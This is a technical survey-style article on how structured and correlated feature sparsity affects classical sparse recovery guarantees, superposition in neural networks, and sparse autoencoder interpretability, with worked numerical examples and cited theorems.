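# Structured and Correlated Sparsity: How Co-occurring Features Change Sparse Recovery, Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders

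## What classical sparse recovery assumes about features

Compressed sensing studies how to recover a vector from fewer linear measurements than the vector has entries. This is impossible for an arbitrary vector, because infinitely many vectors produce the same measurements, but it becomes possible when most of the entries are zero. The theory developed in the 2000s around signals such as images and radar returns, and people who study the inner workings of neural networks have since adopted it. A layer of a network turns each input into a list of numbers, its activations, and many researchers suspect that this list represents far more properties of the input than it has entries. Compressed sensing gives estimates of how many properties can fit and when they can be recovered.

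The best-known theorems of classical sparse recovery either allow every combination of nonzero entries or draw the combination at random. Properties of text and images combine less freely. Fur, ears and eyes tend to appear in the same photograph, and every spaniel is also a dog. Sparsity is *structured* when only some combinations can occur or are likely, and two properties *co-occur* when they are active on the same input more often than they would be if they were independent. How these patterns affect each classical estimate depends on the assumptions behind it.

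### Reading three features from two numbers

A *feature* is a property of the input whose value, by hypothesis, a network represents: that the text is in French, say, or that it mentions a dog. Suppose there are d features with values f, and a layer with m dimensions, where m is smaller than d. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on synthetic data under the model

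h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … (one term for each of the d features).

Here h is the activation vector, and column wᵢ of W is the *feature direction* of feature i, the vector along which the layer adds that feature's value. We assume every direction has length one. The *support* of an input is the set of features that are nonzero on it, and k is the number of features in the support. At most m directions can be mutually perpendicular in m dimensions, so if there are more than m features, some of their directions overlap. *Superposition* means representing more features than there are dimensions, using overlapping directions from which the features can still be read.

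*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example small enough to check by hand. Three directions lie in a plane at 120° to one another, so each pair has inner product −½, and feature values are zero or positive. To read the features, we take the inner product of h with each direction and replace negative results with zero, an operation known as a ReLU. If only the first feature is active, with value 2, the inner products are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU changes both negative numbers to zero, which recovers all three feature values exactly even though h has only two dimensions.

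This readout fails when two features are active. For values (2, 1, 0), the inner products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the first feature comes out too small and the second disappears. A decoder that looks for the nonnegative values with the smallest total can still recover (2, 1, 0) from h. The three directions sum to zero, so the only other feature values that give the same h come from adding the same amount to all three entries, and (2, 1, 0) has the smallest total among the nonnegative candidates. When all three features are equally active, h is zero, as it is when no features are active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases. Successful recovery therefore depends on the directions, the decoder and which supports occur.

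### Coherence and a single linear readout

The inner product of wᵢ with h equals fᵢ plus a sum of terms fⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩, one for each other active feature. That sum is the *interference* on feature i. Its size depends on the *coherence* of W, written μ: the largest absolute inner product between two different unit-length directions. Coherence cannot be arbitrarily small. The Welch bound, which follows from the fact that W has rank at most m, states that

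μ ≥ √((d − m) / (m(d − 1))).

The three directions in the plane meet this bound exactly, at ½. For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions the bound is about 0.015, close to 1/√m.

If every value lies between −1 and 1 and at most k features are active, interference cannot exceed kμ, so the readout is within ε of the true value on every allowed input whenever kμ ≤ ε. Random directions have coherence of order √(log d / m), so m of order k² log d / ε² is enough. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give this short proof and ask whether a better construction could avoid the square. They allow the readout vectors vᵢ to differ from the feature directions, and still find that m must be at least of order (k² / log k) log(d/k). Shi and colleagues state that this bound applies for a fixed tolerance below ½ and k at most of order log d. The required m grows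 only logarithmically with the number of features, so a layer can still hold exponentially many, but it grows almost quadratically with the number active at once.

The proof of their lower bound uses the d × d matrix of inner products ⟨vᵢ, wⱼ⟩. This matrix has rank at most m, and a low-rank matrix cannot be close to the identity, so some off-diagonal entries must be large. Applying this to every sufficiently large subset of features shows that, if m is too small, at least 2k other features interfere noticeably with some feature i. At least k of these interfere with the same sign. On an input where exactly those k features are active, the errors add up and the readout for feature i fails. Such an input exists in principle, but whether it ever occurs depends on the data. Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and an activation function to each readout does not significantly raise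 the number of features a layer can store.

### The restricted isometry property and basis pursuit

A decoder that searches for a sparse explanation of h can manage with far fewer dimensions. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, introduced the condition that makes this work, the *restricted isometry property*. For each k, let δₖ be the smallest number such that

(1 − δₖ)‖f‖² ≤ ‖Wf‖² ≤ (1 + δₖ)‖f‖²

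for every f with at most k nonzero entries. A small δₖ means that W nearly preserves the length of every sparse vector, even though it must send many dense vectors to zero.

If δ₂ₖ is below 1, h determines any f with at most k nonzero entries. Suppose two different vectors, each with at most k nonzero entries, gave the same h. Their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries and W would send it to zero, which is impossible when δ₂ₖ is below 1. Finding f by trying every support would take far too long. *Basis pursuit* instead picks, among all vectors consistent with h, the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, a problem that standard linear programming solves. Candes and Tao prove that basis pursuit returns exactly the right f under a somewhat stricter condition, for which δₖ + δ₂ₖ + δ₃ₖ < ¼ is sufficient.

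Random matrices satisfy such conditions with high probability once m is of order k log(d/k). This is linear in k up to the logarithm, whereas the single linear readout needed almost k². *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues, 2011) shows that no scheme with stable recovery, even a randomized one, can improve on this order. The constant in front of k log(d/k) is not known in general, as *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) notes when it applies the formula to neural networks. The restricted isometry property is usually assumed for a trained network, because checking it for a particular matrix is computationally intractable. *Model-Based Compressive Sensing* (Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues, 2008) describes the problem as NP-complete.

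### Every support, or most supports

The restricted isometry property covers every support of size k, so if W has it, recovery works for all of them, however often each one occurs. Co-occurrence therefore cannot weaken the guarantee, but it can change which k the guarantee must cover. Suppose there are 1,000 features, each active on 1% of inputs. If they fire independently, about 10 are active at a time and 30 almost never are. If they fire in 100 groups of ten, the average is still 10, but about 8% of inputs have 30 or more active features. A guarantee for k = 10 does not cover those inputs.

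Guarantees for most supports allow much larger k, but they assume that the support is random. *The Sparsity Gap* (Tropp, 2010) shows the difference for a fixed dictionary, meaning a fixed set of directions. Coherence alone ensures a unique sparsest explanation when k < ½(1/μ + 1), which allows at most 33 active features in the example with 4,096 dimensions. In general this limit is of order √m, and coherence alone cannot do better because some structured supports fail at that size. For example, in a dictionary made of single spikes and sine waves, √m evenly spaced spikes produce exactly the same signal as √m sine waves. If the support is instead drawn uniformly at random, then under mild conditions on the dictionary and with generic values, the sparsest explanation is unique for k up to order m / log d, except with probability of order 1/d. Evenly spaced supports still fail, but a uniform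 draw rarely produces one.

Other theorems randomize different parts of the problem. *Sparsity and Incoherence in Compressive Sampling* (Candès and Romberg, 2006) allows any fixed support but assumes that the nonzero values have random signs. This is little help when feature values are never negative, as in the synthetic data of Elhage and colleagues. *Nonuniform Sparse Recovery with Subgaussian Matrices* (Ayaz and Rauhut, 2010) fixes the whole vector f and draws W at random. For basis pursuit, it gives an explicit condition that becomes m ≥ 2k ln(3d/ε) for large d and k, where ε is the probability of failure.

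*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives guarantees for the linear readout that hold with high probability rather than in the worst case, so the required m no longer grows quadratically with k. Random directions have inner products of typical size 1/√m, which are equally likely to be positive or negative. Interference from k of them therefore grows like √(k/m), compared with k/√m in the worst case. Keeping the interference below a fixed tolerance takes m of order k log d.

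For a million features with ten active, a failure probability of 1% and, for the linear readout, an error tolerance of ½ and no noise, the formulas give:

| Decoder | Supports covered | Dimensions sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout (Garg and colleagues) | every support | about 25,800 |
| Linear readout (Vompa) | one support, chosen before W | about 1,530 |
| Basis pursuit, exact recovery | every support | 115 times an unknown constant |
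| Basis pursuit, exact recovery (Ayaz and Rauhut) | one vector, chosen before W | about 390, somewhat more at k this small |

The savings from fixing the support first are large, but they require W to be drawn independently of the supports. A trained network violates this condition because it learns its directions from the same data that determine which features fire together. Vompa's simulations don't test this case, because they use random directions and choose the active features uniformly.

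In another example from Shi and colleagues, two features that are each either 0 or 1 are stored in one dimension, in opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂. A ReLU readout makes a mistake only when both are active, because they then cancel. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently, both are active on one input in 10,000, and the readout explains 99% of each feature's variance. If half the occurrences of each feature instead coincide with the other, with the same rates and directions, the readout explains less than half of the variance.

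### When the directions are unknown

So far we have assumed that W is known, as it is when an engineer designs a sensor. In a trained network, however, an observer sees only activations. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns to reconstruct activations as sparse sums of directions, and so estimates W and f together. Its encoder computes a = ReLU(Eh + b), where E is a learned matrix and b is a learned vector of offsets. Each entry of a is a *latent*. Its decoder computes ĥ = Da + c, where the columns of D are the learned directions and c is another learned offset. Training minimizes the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty λ‖a‖₁ that pushes latents toward zero. A TopK autoencoder drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents on each input. The average number of active latents per input is called *L0*.

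An SAE encoder computes its feature activations in one pass. Vompa compares the ReLU version to an iterative sparse solver stopped after its first estimate, and the TopK version to a single thresholding step. The encoder therefore has the limits of a linear readout, even though the network under study might pack its features more densely and read them with a more complex computation. Vompa addresses this with an encoder that repeatedly corrects its estimate using the remaining reconstruction error.

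A better encoder does not guarantee that the learned directions are right. The training loss contains h but not f, so a latent may not match a feature. Even a perfect SAE would have two vectors for each feature, a row of E for reading it and a column of D for writing it. Garg and colleagues point out that these vectors need not be parallel, so a difference in their directions does not mean the SAE has failed.

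### Three departures from the classical picture

Features in real data differ from the classical assumptions in three ways: some supports never or rarely occur, features fire at unequal rates, and features that fire together have similar directions. Any one of these can occur without the others.

Co-occurrence can exclude some supports entirely. Twenty features with eight active have 125,970 possible supports, but if the features come in five groups of four, and each group is either fully active or fully inactive, only 10 remain. A guarantee for every support still covers these 10, though a decoder restricted to them may need fewer dimensions. A guarantee for most supports could fail on all 10, because they make up less than 0.01% of the total, and a test on uniformly drawn supports would almost certainly miss the failure. Excluded supports also matter for learning W. *A Testable Theory of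 Atomic Features* (2026) proves that, for a well-behaved W, any rival dictionary that is efficient in both size and number of active features is either the same dictionary or sometimes needs at least twice as many active features. The proof assumes that the data cover each combination of features, an assumption that grouped data violate.

Unequal rates cause problems even when features fire independently. In most of their experiments, Elhage and colleagues gave every feature the same chance of being active. Word frequencies instead fall roughly in inverse proportion to rank, and Shi and colleagues report a measured exponent near 1 for the tokens that language models read. If a million features followed that pattern with ten active on average, the hundred most common would account for about 36% of all activity, against 0.01% under a uniform draw. A theorem about uniformly random supports would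 then describe inputs that hardly ever occur. Rates also affect the directions a network assigns to features. When Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two dimensions, equal rates gave a regular pentagon. Making one feature more frequent pushed the others away from it, and making it rare enough caused the network to drop it.

Similar directions affect even the guarantees that cover every support. Vompa's example is "Christmas" and "December", which often appear together and can have similar directions. For two unit vectors, δ₂ is the absolute value of their inner product, and δ₂ₖ is never smaller than δ₂. Vompa quotes a commonly used sufficient condition for basis pursuit, δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1, or about 0.41. A single pair of features with inner product 0.5 therefore rules out that guarantee for the whole dictionary, at every k. Recovery may still succeed, because the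 condition is not necessary, but proving it requires a different argument.

When a feature is read out along its own direction in 4,096 dimensions, nine other active features with random directions and value 1 contribute interference of around 0.05. If those nine instead have inner products of 0.3 with the feature, the interference is 2.7, more than the feature's own contribution. This interference can strengthen the reading of a feature that is present, but it also produces a reading for an absent feature when the features it usually occurs with are active. A different readout vector can reduce the interference. Garg and colleagues construct dictionaries in which all feature directions are nearly parallel and every feature is still linearly readable, because each readout vector is nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions. However, these readout vectors are longer, so they amplify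 noise.

### Co-occurring supports and correlated values

"Correlated features" can mean features that are active on the same inputs (co-occurrence) or features whose values are related when they are active. Elhage and colleagues built sets of features that have only co-occurrence. The features in a set are always zero together or nonzero together, but each nonzero value is drawn independently.

An ordinary correlation coefficient doesn't separate whether features fire together from whether their values move together when they do. Suppose two features always fire together, on 5% of inputs, with independent values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Their correlation over all inputs is about 0.74, entirely because they are zero on the same inputs. If the values instead range from −1 to 1, the correlation is zero, although the features still fire on the same inputs. So we can't infer from a low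 correlation that features fire independently, or from a high one that their values move together.

If two features always fire together in fixed proportion, activations vary along only one combined direction, and the data don't distinguish the two original directions. If the features fire together but their values vary independently, activations spread over a plane. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy* observes that this plane has infinitely many perpendicular pairs of axes, and that the autoencoder's training data don't indicate which pair the experimenter started with.

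## Checking whether a guarantee for random supports covers the data

A theorem about randomly drawn supports holds for most supports drawn that way, so it applies to a network only if real inputs produce similar supports. To check this, we need to know what makes a support easy or hard to recover, which is mainly how close its active directions are to perpendicular to one another.

### Conditioning of the active directions

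Suppose a decoder knows which k features are active and only has to find their values. Let A contain the k active columns of W, and let G = AᵀA be the matrix of inner products between them. Least squares estimates the values as G⁻¹Aᵀh. If the active directions are perpendicular, G is the identity and the decoder can read each value separately. If one active direction is a combination of the others, G has no inverse and several sets of values give the same h. Between these extremes, noise of variance σ² in each dimension of h becomes noise of variance σ²(G⁻¹)ᵢᵢ in the estimate of feature i, which can be much larger than σ².

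A support is *well conditioned* when every eigenvalue of G is close to 1. We write θ for the largest distance between an eigenvalue and 1. The restricted isometry constant δₖ is the largest θ over all supports of size at most k. A theorem for random supports requires only that θ be small for most supports.

Conditioning also matters when the decoder has to find the support. Tropp's *On the Conditioning of Random Subdictionaries* starts from a known test for basis pursuit. For each inactive feature j, the test projects wⱼ onto the span of the active directions and writes the projection as a combination of those directions. It then multiplies each coefficient by the sign of the corresponding active value and adds the results. If the total is strictly between −1 and 1 for every inactive feature, basis pursuit returns the right f. The coefficients are computed using G⁻¹, so they can be large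 when the active directions are nearly dependent.

If every eigenvalue of G is at least ½, the vector of coefficients has length at most 2μ√k. In the worst case all the terms have the same sign, and their sum reaches 2μk. With independent random signs the terms mostly cancel, and the sum is usually no larger than the length of the vector. Tropp concludes that basis pursuit then fails with probability at most 2ε if k ≤ 1/(8μ² log(d/ε)). When μ is near 1/√m, this allows k of order m / log d.

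### Why most uniformly drawn supports are well conditioned

For any support at all, θ ≤ (k − 1)μ, which again is useful only up to k of order √m. Tropp gets past this limit by drawing the k columns uniformly at random. The result depends on the coherence and on the spectral norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The squared norm is at least d/m, and it equals d/m for a *tight frame*, a dictionary that covers all directions in the space evenly. For a tight frame with at least 2m columns, the average θ is at most

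C μ √(k log(k + 1)),

where C is a constant. Roughly speaking, the (k − 1)μ in the worst-case bound is the sum of k − 1 inner products, and random selection replaces this sum with the square root of the sum of their squares. With μ near 1/√m, most supports are well conditioned up to k of order m / log m.

Later versions of the theorem place an even weaker condition on the coherence. According to the summary in *Restricted isometry property of random subdictionaries* (2015), it is enough for μ to be of order 1/log d and for ‖W‖² to be of order d/(k log d). The permitted coherence no longer shrinks as k grows.

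The constants are too large for these theorems to certify a real layer. Tropp's proof gives C ≈ 12. In 4,096 dimensions with μ = 1/64, the bound on the average θ stays below 1 for only about a dozen active features, whereas the worst-case bound does so for up to 64. *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantees of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2012) quotes a version with explicit constants that requires μ ≤ 1/(240 log d). For 10,000 features, that limit is about 0.00045, and by the Welch bound a dictionary that meets it needs at least 9,980 dimensions.

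The theorems are more useful as a guide to what to measure. Although checking the restricted isometry property is intractable, checking one support only requires the eigenvalues of a k × k matrix. Anyone with an estimate of W and a sample of supports can compute θ for each support and see how often it is large. For a trained network, the estimate and the supports usually come from a sparse autoencoder, so the result is only as reliable as the autoencoder.

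The coherence condition cannot be dropped altogether. Tropp considers a dictionary made of two copies of the same m perpendicular directions. Its spectral norm is only √2, but once k is well above √m, a uniformly random support usually includes both copies of some direction, as in the birthday problem. The coefficients of two identical columns cannot be determined separately.

Only part of the support needs to be random. For a dictionary made of two different sets of m perpendicular directions, with coherence 1/√m, Tropp's results hold for supports that combine an arbitrary choice of order m / log m features from the first set with a random draw of order m from the second. Features in the first set can co-occur in any pattern because their directions are perpendicular.

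### Unequal firing rates

A uniform draw gives every feature the same chance of being active. Ruetz and Schnass (2020), in *Submatrices with non-uniformly selected random supports and insights into sparse approximation*, let feature i have its own rate pᵢ, with the rates adding up to k. Their model flips an independent coin for each feature and keeps only the supports with exactly k active features. The key quantity is

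v = the largest value, over all features i, of Σⱼ pⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩², with the sum over j ≠ i.

The probability of a badly conditioned support then satisfies

Pr(θ ≥ r) ≤ 216 d · exp(−min{ r² / (4e²v), r / (2μ) }),

provided r is above a threshold that depends on the same inner products and rates.

The sum weights each squared inner product by how often the other feature fires. A feature that is active on half of all inputs and has an inner product of 0.3 with wᵢ adds 0.045 to the sum for feature i. If it were active on only one input in 10,000, it would add 0.000009. Rare features can therefore overlap more than frequent ones, which need low coherence with all other features. But μ appears in the bound unweighted, so a single very similar pair weakens the bound however rarely its features fire.

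Ruetz and Schnass derive conditions for several decoders. Assuming random signs, basis pursuit recovers the right values with probability at least 1 − ε if μ ≤ 1/(4 log(220d/ε)), v ≤ 1/(16e² log(220d/ε)), and a condition on the threshold holds. For 10,000 features and a 1% chance of failure, the limits are about 0.013 for μ and 0.00044 for v. Random directions with equal rates have v near k/m, so 20 active features would need about 45,000 dimensions, which is more than the 10,000 features.

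The result for orthogonal matching pursuit doesn't need random signs, which makes it more relevant to features that are never negative. This decoder repeatedly picks the direction with the largest inner product with the unexplained part of h, then refits the values for all the directions it has picked so far. The guarantee is strongest when the active values fall off quickly in size. If they are all equal, the condition on v becomes at least as strict as 1/(16e²k), which again limits k to order √m.

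An experiment on image patches suggests that the rate-weighted quantities are informative well outside the theorem's range. The features are wavelets, small wave-like patterns at different positions and scales, and the large ones are active much more often than the small ones. Ruetz and Schnass took 1,000 patches of 64 × 64 pixels and compared sampling frequencies uniformly with sampling some more heavily than others, using 512 measurements in each case. The nonuniform matrix had a much lower √v than the uniform one (0.84 against 3.80) and a lower mean squared error (0.06 against 0.18). Choosing the matrix with the lower coherence would have given the larger error, because coherence was 0.89 for the uniform matrix and 0.98 for the nonuniform one.

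When the dictionary is fixed, the readout can still adapt to the rates. The same paper proposes using the columns of (WPWᵀ)⁻¹W as readout vectors, where P is the diagonal matrix of rates and each column is scaled to have inner product 1 with its own feature direction. These vectors minimize the total squared interference, weighted by rate.

This model does not account for co-occurrence. Features fire independently except that the total number firing is fixed, and fixing that total changes the failure bound by at most a factor of two. The matrix P contains how often each feature fires, but not which features fire together.

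### Supports that avoid similar directions

Schnass (2026), in *Conditioning of incoherent sub-dictionaries sampled from a coherent dictionary*, considers dictionaries that contain very similar directions. Large wavelet dictionaries are an example, because adding more wavelets makes neighbouring ones more alike. A uniform draw from such a dictionary is likely to include similar directions and be badly conditioned, and so is a draw that favours the more frequent features. Schnass's model again flips an independent coin for each feature, but discards any support containing two directions whose inner product exceeds a cutoff μ₀ in absolute value. If each feature has rate k/d before this step and the dictionary is a tight frame, then

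Pr(θ > r) ≤ 54 d · exp(−min{ r / (6μ₀), m r² / (36k) })

for r ≥ 6k/m. The coherence of the whole dictionary has disappeared from the bound, leaving only the cutoff. With μ₀ of order 1/log d, the expected support size can be of order m / log d (d / log K in the paper's notation, where d is the dimension and K the size of the dictionary). A dictionary can therefore contain nearly identical directions without harming recovery, as long as they are not active together.

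This condition is reasonable in image processing, because the same image can be described by many combinations of wavelets, and an analyst can choose one that avoids using two similar wavelets at once. An analyst can't choose which features are present in a network's input. If a passage mentions both Christmas and December, both features are active, however similar their directions. Real features may even do the opposite of what Schnass's model assumes, because the relation between two features may make them fire together and also make their directions similar.

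### Similar features that fire together

Suppose there are 10,000 features in 5,000 pairs, with an inner product of 0.9 within each pair, and exactly 20 features are active on every input. If the features fire independently, apart from the fixed total, the expected number of fully active pairs is 5,000 × (20 × 19)/(10,000 × 9,999), or about 0.02. If the features of a pair always fire together, every input has 10 fully active pairs. Each feature is active on 0.2% of inputs in both cases, so the bound of Ruetz and Schnass is the same for both.

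Inside an active pair, G has diagonal entries of 1 and off-diagonal entries of 0.9. Its inverse has diagonal entries of 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, so each value has about 5.3 times the noise variance it would have if the directions were perpendicular. The table compares the two cases for a decoder that knows the support, ignoring any overlap between different pairs.

| | Independent firing | Paired firing |
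|---|---|---|
| Fully active pairs per input | about 0.02 | 10 |
| Smallest eigenvalue of G | 1 on about 98% of inputs | 0.1 on every input |
| Total noise variance over the 20 values | about 20.2σ² | about 105σ² |
| Inputs that Schnass's model would discard | about 2% | all |

The extra noise affects only how the signal is divided between the two features. The estimate of f₁ + f₂ has variance 1.05σ², less than the 2σ² for perpendicular directions, while the estimate of f₁ − f₂ has variance 20σ². If σ is 0.1 and the true values are 1 and 0.5, the standard error is about 0.1 for the sum but 0.45 for the difference, almost as large as the true difference of 0.5.

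*Compressed Sensing with Coherent and Redundant Dictionaries* (2010) makes the same distinction using the extreme case of two identical columns. No method can recover their separate coefficients, but it may still be possible to recover the signal they produce together. An accurate reconstruction of h is therefore weak evidence that the individual feature values are right.

A decoder that also has to find the support faces another problem. If both features in a pair have value 1, one of the two directions alone can account for 95% of the squared length of their combined contribution, so a decoder that favours sparse answers may well select only that direction. *Greedy Signal Space Methods for incoherence and beyond* (2013) describes this kind of confusion for dictionaries in which each direction closely resembles a few others. It proposes selecting only directions that are not too similar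 to each other, then adding the close neighbours of every selected direction. This could find exactly the right 20 features when features fire in pairs, but it would usually add about 20 wrong ones when they fire independently.

No published guarantee appears to cover random supports in which features fire together because their directions are similar. The closest is a theorem in *Conditioning of Random Block Subdictionaries with Applications to Block-Sparse Recovery and Regression* (Bajwa, Duarte and Calderbank, 2013). It applies to supports formed by dividing the dictionary into blocks and drawing whole blocks uniformly at random. For suitable dictionaries, most of these supports are well conditioned, up to a total size of order m / log d. Features in the same block always fire together, but the theorem limits the *block coherence*, which measures similarity within and between blocks. When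 the blocks are pairs, the proof needs the inner product within a pair to be less than 1/12, or about 0.08. A better proof could not extend the result to pairs with an inner product of 0.9, because the theorem concludes that every eigenvalue of G is at least ½, and any support containing such a pair has an eigenvalue of 0.1 or less.

If the pairs are known, we can partly avoid this problem by replacing the two directions in each pair with their sum and their difference, each rescaled to length one. These new directions are perpendicular and span the same plane. If the planes of different pairs are dissimilar enough, the theorem of Bajwa and colleagues applies to the new dictionary and implies that the contribution of each active pair is well determined. However, converting that contribution back into two separate feature values brings back the factor of 5.3.

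### The flip test

The eigenvalue check needs only the supports, but it doesn't show how a particular decoder performs on them. The *flip test* does this by moving the same values to different features. Bastounis and Hansen (2014), in *On the absence of the RIP in real-world applications of compressed sensing*, describe the procedure:

1. Take a vector f from real data, compute h = Wf, recover f from h with basis pursuit, and record the error.
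2. Permute the entries of f. The original version of the test reverses their order.
3. Compute the new measurements with the same W, recover the permuted vector, and undo the permutation.
4. Compare the two errors.

The restricted isometry property bounds the error by a constant times the distance from f to the nearest vector with k nonzero entries. Permuting the entries of f leaves that distance unchanged, so both recoveries have the same bound. If the first recovery is accurate and the second is poor, the property cannot explain the first one's success. One permutation with poor recovery is enough to show this, but similar errors on a few permutations don't prove that the property holds.

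Bastounis and Hansen report that the property is absent in all nine imaging applications they list, including magnetic resonance imaging, tomography, electron microscopy and radio interferometry. Compressed sensing works well in these fields, but reversing the order of the wavelet coefficients ruins the reconstruction. In one example this happened even with 97% of the possible measurements.

This happens because the sampling pattern is matched to the structure of images. Wavelet coefficients come in levels from coarse to fine, and a large fraction of the coarse coefficients are nonzero but only a small fraction of the fine ones are. Successful sampling schemes therefore measure the coarse levels almost completely and the fine levels sparsely. Reversing the order of the coefficients moves many large ones into the finest level, where there are too few measurements to recover them. Jones, Adcock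 and Hansen (2014), in *On Asymptotic Incoherence and its Implications for Compressed Sensing of Inverse Problems*, ran the test on a brain image and concluded that the best sampling pattern depends on where the nonzero coefficients are as well as how many there are.

### Sparsity in levels

The fix replaces the single limit k with a separate limit for each level. A vector is *sparse in levels* if it has at most s₁ nonzero entries in the first level, at most s₂ in the second, and so on. W has the restricted isometry property in levels if it nearly preserves the length of every such vector.

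The flip test can also check this model if the permutations move coefficients only within their own level. Bastounis and Hansen tried 1,000 such permutations on each of four image problems, and the errors barely changed. With about 12% of the measurements, for example, the relative error stayed between 3.90% and 4.06%. A coefficient's position within its level therefore hardly mattered, although moving coefficients between levels had ruined the recovery.

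They also prove that basis pursuit recovers every vector that is sparse in levels if the isometry constant, computed with all the limits doubled, is below

1 / √(L(√η + ¼)² + 1),

where L is the number of levels and η is the largest ratio between two of the limits. With a single level this is about 0.62, which matches a standard condition for ordinary sparsity. With five levels and a ratio of 10 it drops to about 0.13. Some such penalty is unavoidable, because the paper constructs matrices for which recovery fails when the condition depends more weakly on L or η.

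A simpler alternative gives each coefficient a weight and limits the total weight of the nonzero entries. Bastounis and Hansen find that this doesn't solve the problem for wavelets, because a vector can still reach the limit with nonzero entries in a single level.

Li and Adcock (2018), in *Compressed sensing with local structure*, prove that suitably designed measurements have the property in levels. Their main example measures Fourier frequencies of a signal that is sparse in Haar wavelets, a simple step-shaped family. The Haar basis also includes a constant function, which appears only at frequency zero. Uniform random sampling is likely to miss that frequency and works poorly in practice, so the scheme divides the frequencies into bands and samples each at its own rate. The number of samples a band needs depends on how many coefficients are active in each level and how strongly that level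 overlaps with the band.

For features in a network, the natural counterpart of a wavelet level is a band of features with similar firing rates. Relative to band size, the limit on active features would be higher for a small band of common features than for a large band of rare ones. Separate limits account for unequal firing rates but not for similar features that fire together. Even if two features with inner product 0.9 are in different bands, the doubled limits allow both to be active in the same vector. The isometry constant is therefore at least 0.9, above the 0.62 allowed for a single level.

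The flip test can still detect the effect of such pairs in a learned dictionary. One can take the latent values of a sparse autoencoder as f and its decoder directions as W, generate activations from them, and add the same amount of noise before each recovery. Without noise, the recovery method might separate even very similar directions exactly. Permuting only among latents with similar firing rates keeps unequal rates from affecting the comparison.

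The error may then fall after permutation, whereas in imaging it rises. In the example with 5,000 pairs, a random permutation breaks up almost all the active pairs, and the total noise variance for a decoder that knows the support falls from 105σ² to about 20.2σ². A lower error after permutation therefore suggests that features with similar directions tend to fire together in the real data. However, the test treats the autoencoder's latents as the true features, so it would miss a pair that the autoencoder had already merged into one latent.

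## Counting the dimensions that structured features need

Structure can break a guarantee, but it can also let a layer use fewer dimensions, because a decoder has fewer possibilities to tell apart when most combinations of features never occur. To work out how many fewer dimensions the layer needs, we count the supports that can occur.

### Supports as a union of subspaces

The vectors f that are zero outside a fixed support of k features form a k-dimensional subspace, with one axis for each active feature. Sparse vectors therefore fill a union of subspaces, one for each choice of k features out of d. Structured sparsity keeps only some of these subspaces, and we write S for the number of supports it allows. Duarte and Eldar (2011) point out in *Structured Compressed Sensing* that the sum of two vectors from such a union usually lies outside it.

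As before, a decoder can recover f only if W never sends the difference between two distinct allowed vectors to zero. Almost every W with m = 2k meets this condition, because such a difference has at most 2k nonzero entries and any 2k columns of W are linearly independent. The required m doesn't depend on the total number of features. Structure usually doesn't reduce it either, because if two allowed supports of size k share no features, the differences between their vectors fill all 2k dimensions.

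However, Baraniuk and colleagues note that recovery from only 2k measurements is not stable when there is noise. Two very different vectors may give almost the same h. Blumensath (2018), in *Sampling and reconstructing signals from a union of linear subspaces*, rules this out by requiring positive constants α and β such that

α‖f − f′‖² ≤ ‖W(f − f′)‖² ≤ β‖f − f′‖²

for every two allowed vectors f and f′. If α is positive, different vectors always give different activations. If α is also well above zero, a small amount of noise in h causes only a small error in f. Keeping α well above zero takes extra dimensions, and the number of extra dimensions depends on S.

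### Why the count has two parts

Suppose we draw the entries of W at random, scaled so that each column has length close to 1. We want W to nearly preserve the length of every allowed vector.

For a single vector f of length 1, ‖Wf‖² is a sum of m independent random terms and averages 1. The probability that it differs from 1 by more than δ falls exponentially with mδ².

To bound how much W distorts the vectors on a support, we only have to check a finite set of them. If every other vector of length 1 is close enough to a checked one, W can't distort it much more. In k dimensions, (1 + 2/ε)ᵏ points are enough to put every vector of length 1 within ε of a checked one. We can show this by comparing volumes, since balls of radius ε/2 around points at least ε apart do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + ε/2. For a distortion tolerance of δ, about (12/δ)ᵏ points are enough,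 so each additional active feature multiplies the number of points by about 12/δ.

Doing this for all S supports gives S(12/δ)ᵏ points. The probability that W fails on at least one of them is at most the number of points times the probability that it fails on a single point. The single-point probability falls exponentially with m, so the required m is proportional to the logarithm of the number of points, which is ln S + k ln(12/δ).

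Baraniuk and colleagues state the result as a theorem, which they credit to Blumensath and Davies (2008), in *Sampling Theorems for Signals from the Union of Finite-Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. W has the *model-based restricted isometry property* with constant δ if it satisfies the usual restricted isometry inequality for every f with an allowed support, rather than for every sparse f. Let the model consist of S subspaces of dimension k, and let W have independent, identically distributed entries whose distribution has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Then for any t > 0, W has this property with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ if

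m ≥ (2 / (Cδ²)) · (ln(2S) + k ln(12/δ) + t),

where C is a positive constant. The term ln(2S) is the cost of naming the support, and k ln(12/δ) is the cost of the active values. Duarte and Eldar observe that structure reduces only the naming cost, because the number of active values is the same with or without it.

Stable recovery also requires the property to hold for differences between allowed vectors. There are at most S² pairs of supports, and each pair covers at most 2k features, so both terms in the dimension count at most double and the rates stay the same.

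### Groups

Without structure, S is the number of ways to choose k features out of d, which is at most (ed/k)ᵏ. The logarithm of this bound is k(1 + ln(d/k)), so the theorem gives the usual m of order k log(d/k).

Now suppose the features come in N groups of J features each, and exactly K groups are fully active. The decoder has to identify K groups but still has to recover JK values, so Baraniuk and colleagues find that m of order

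JK + K log(N/K)

is enough. In our notation d = NJ and k = JK, so this is k + (k/J) log(d/k). Grouping divides the naming cost by J. Once J is larger than log(d/k), the cost of the values dominates and the total is of order k.

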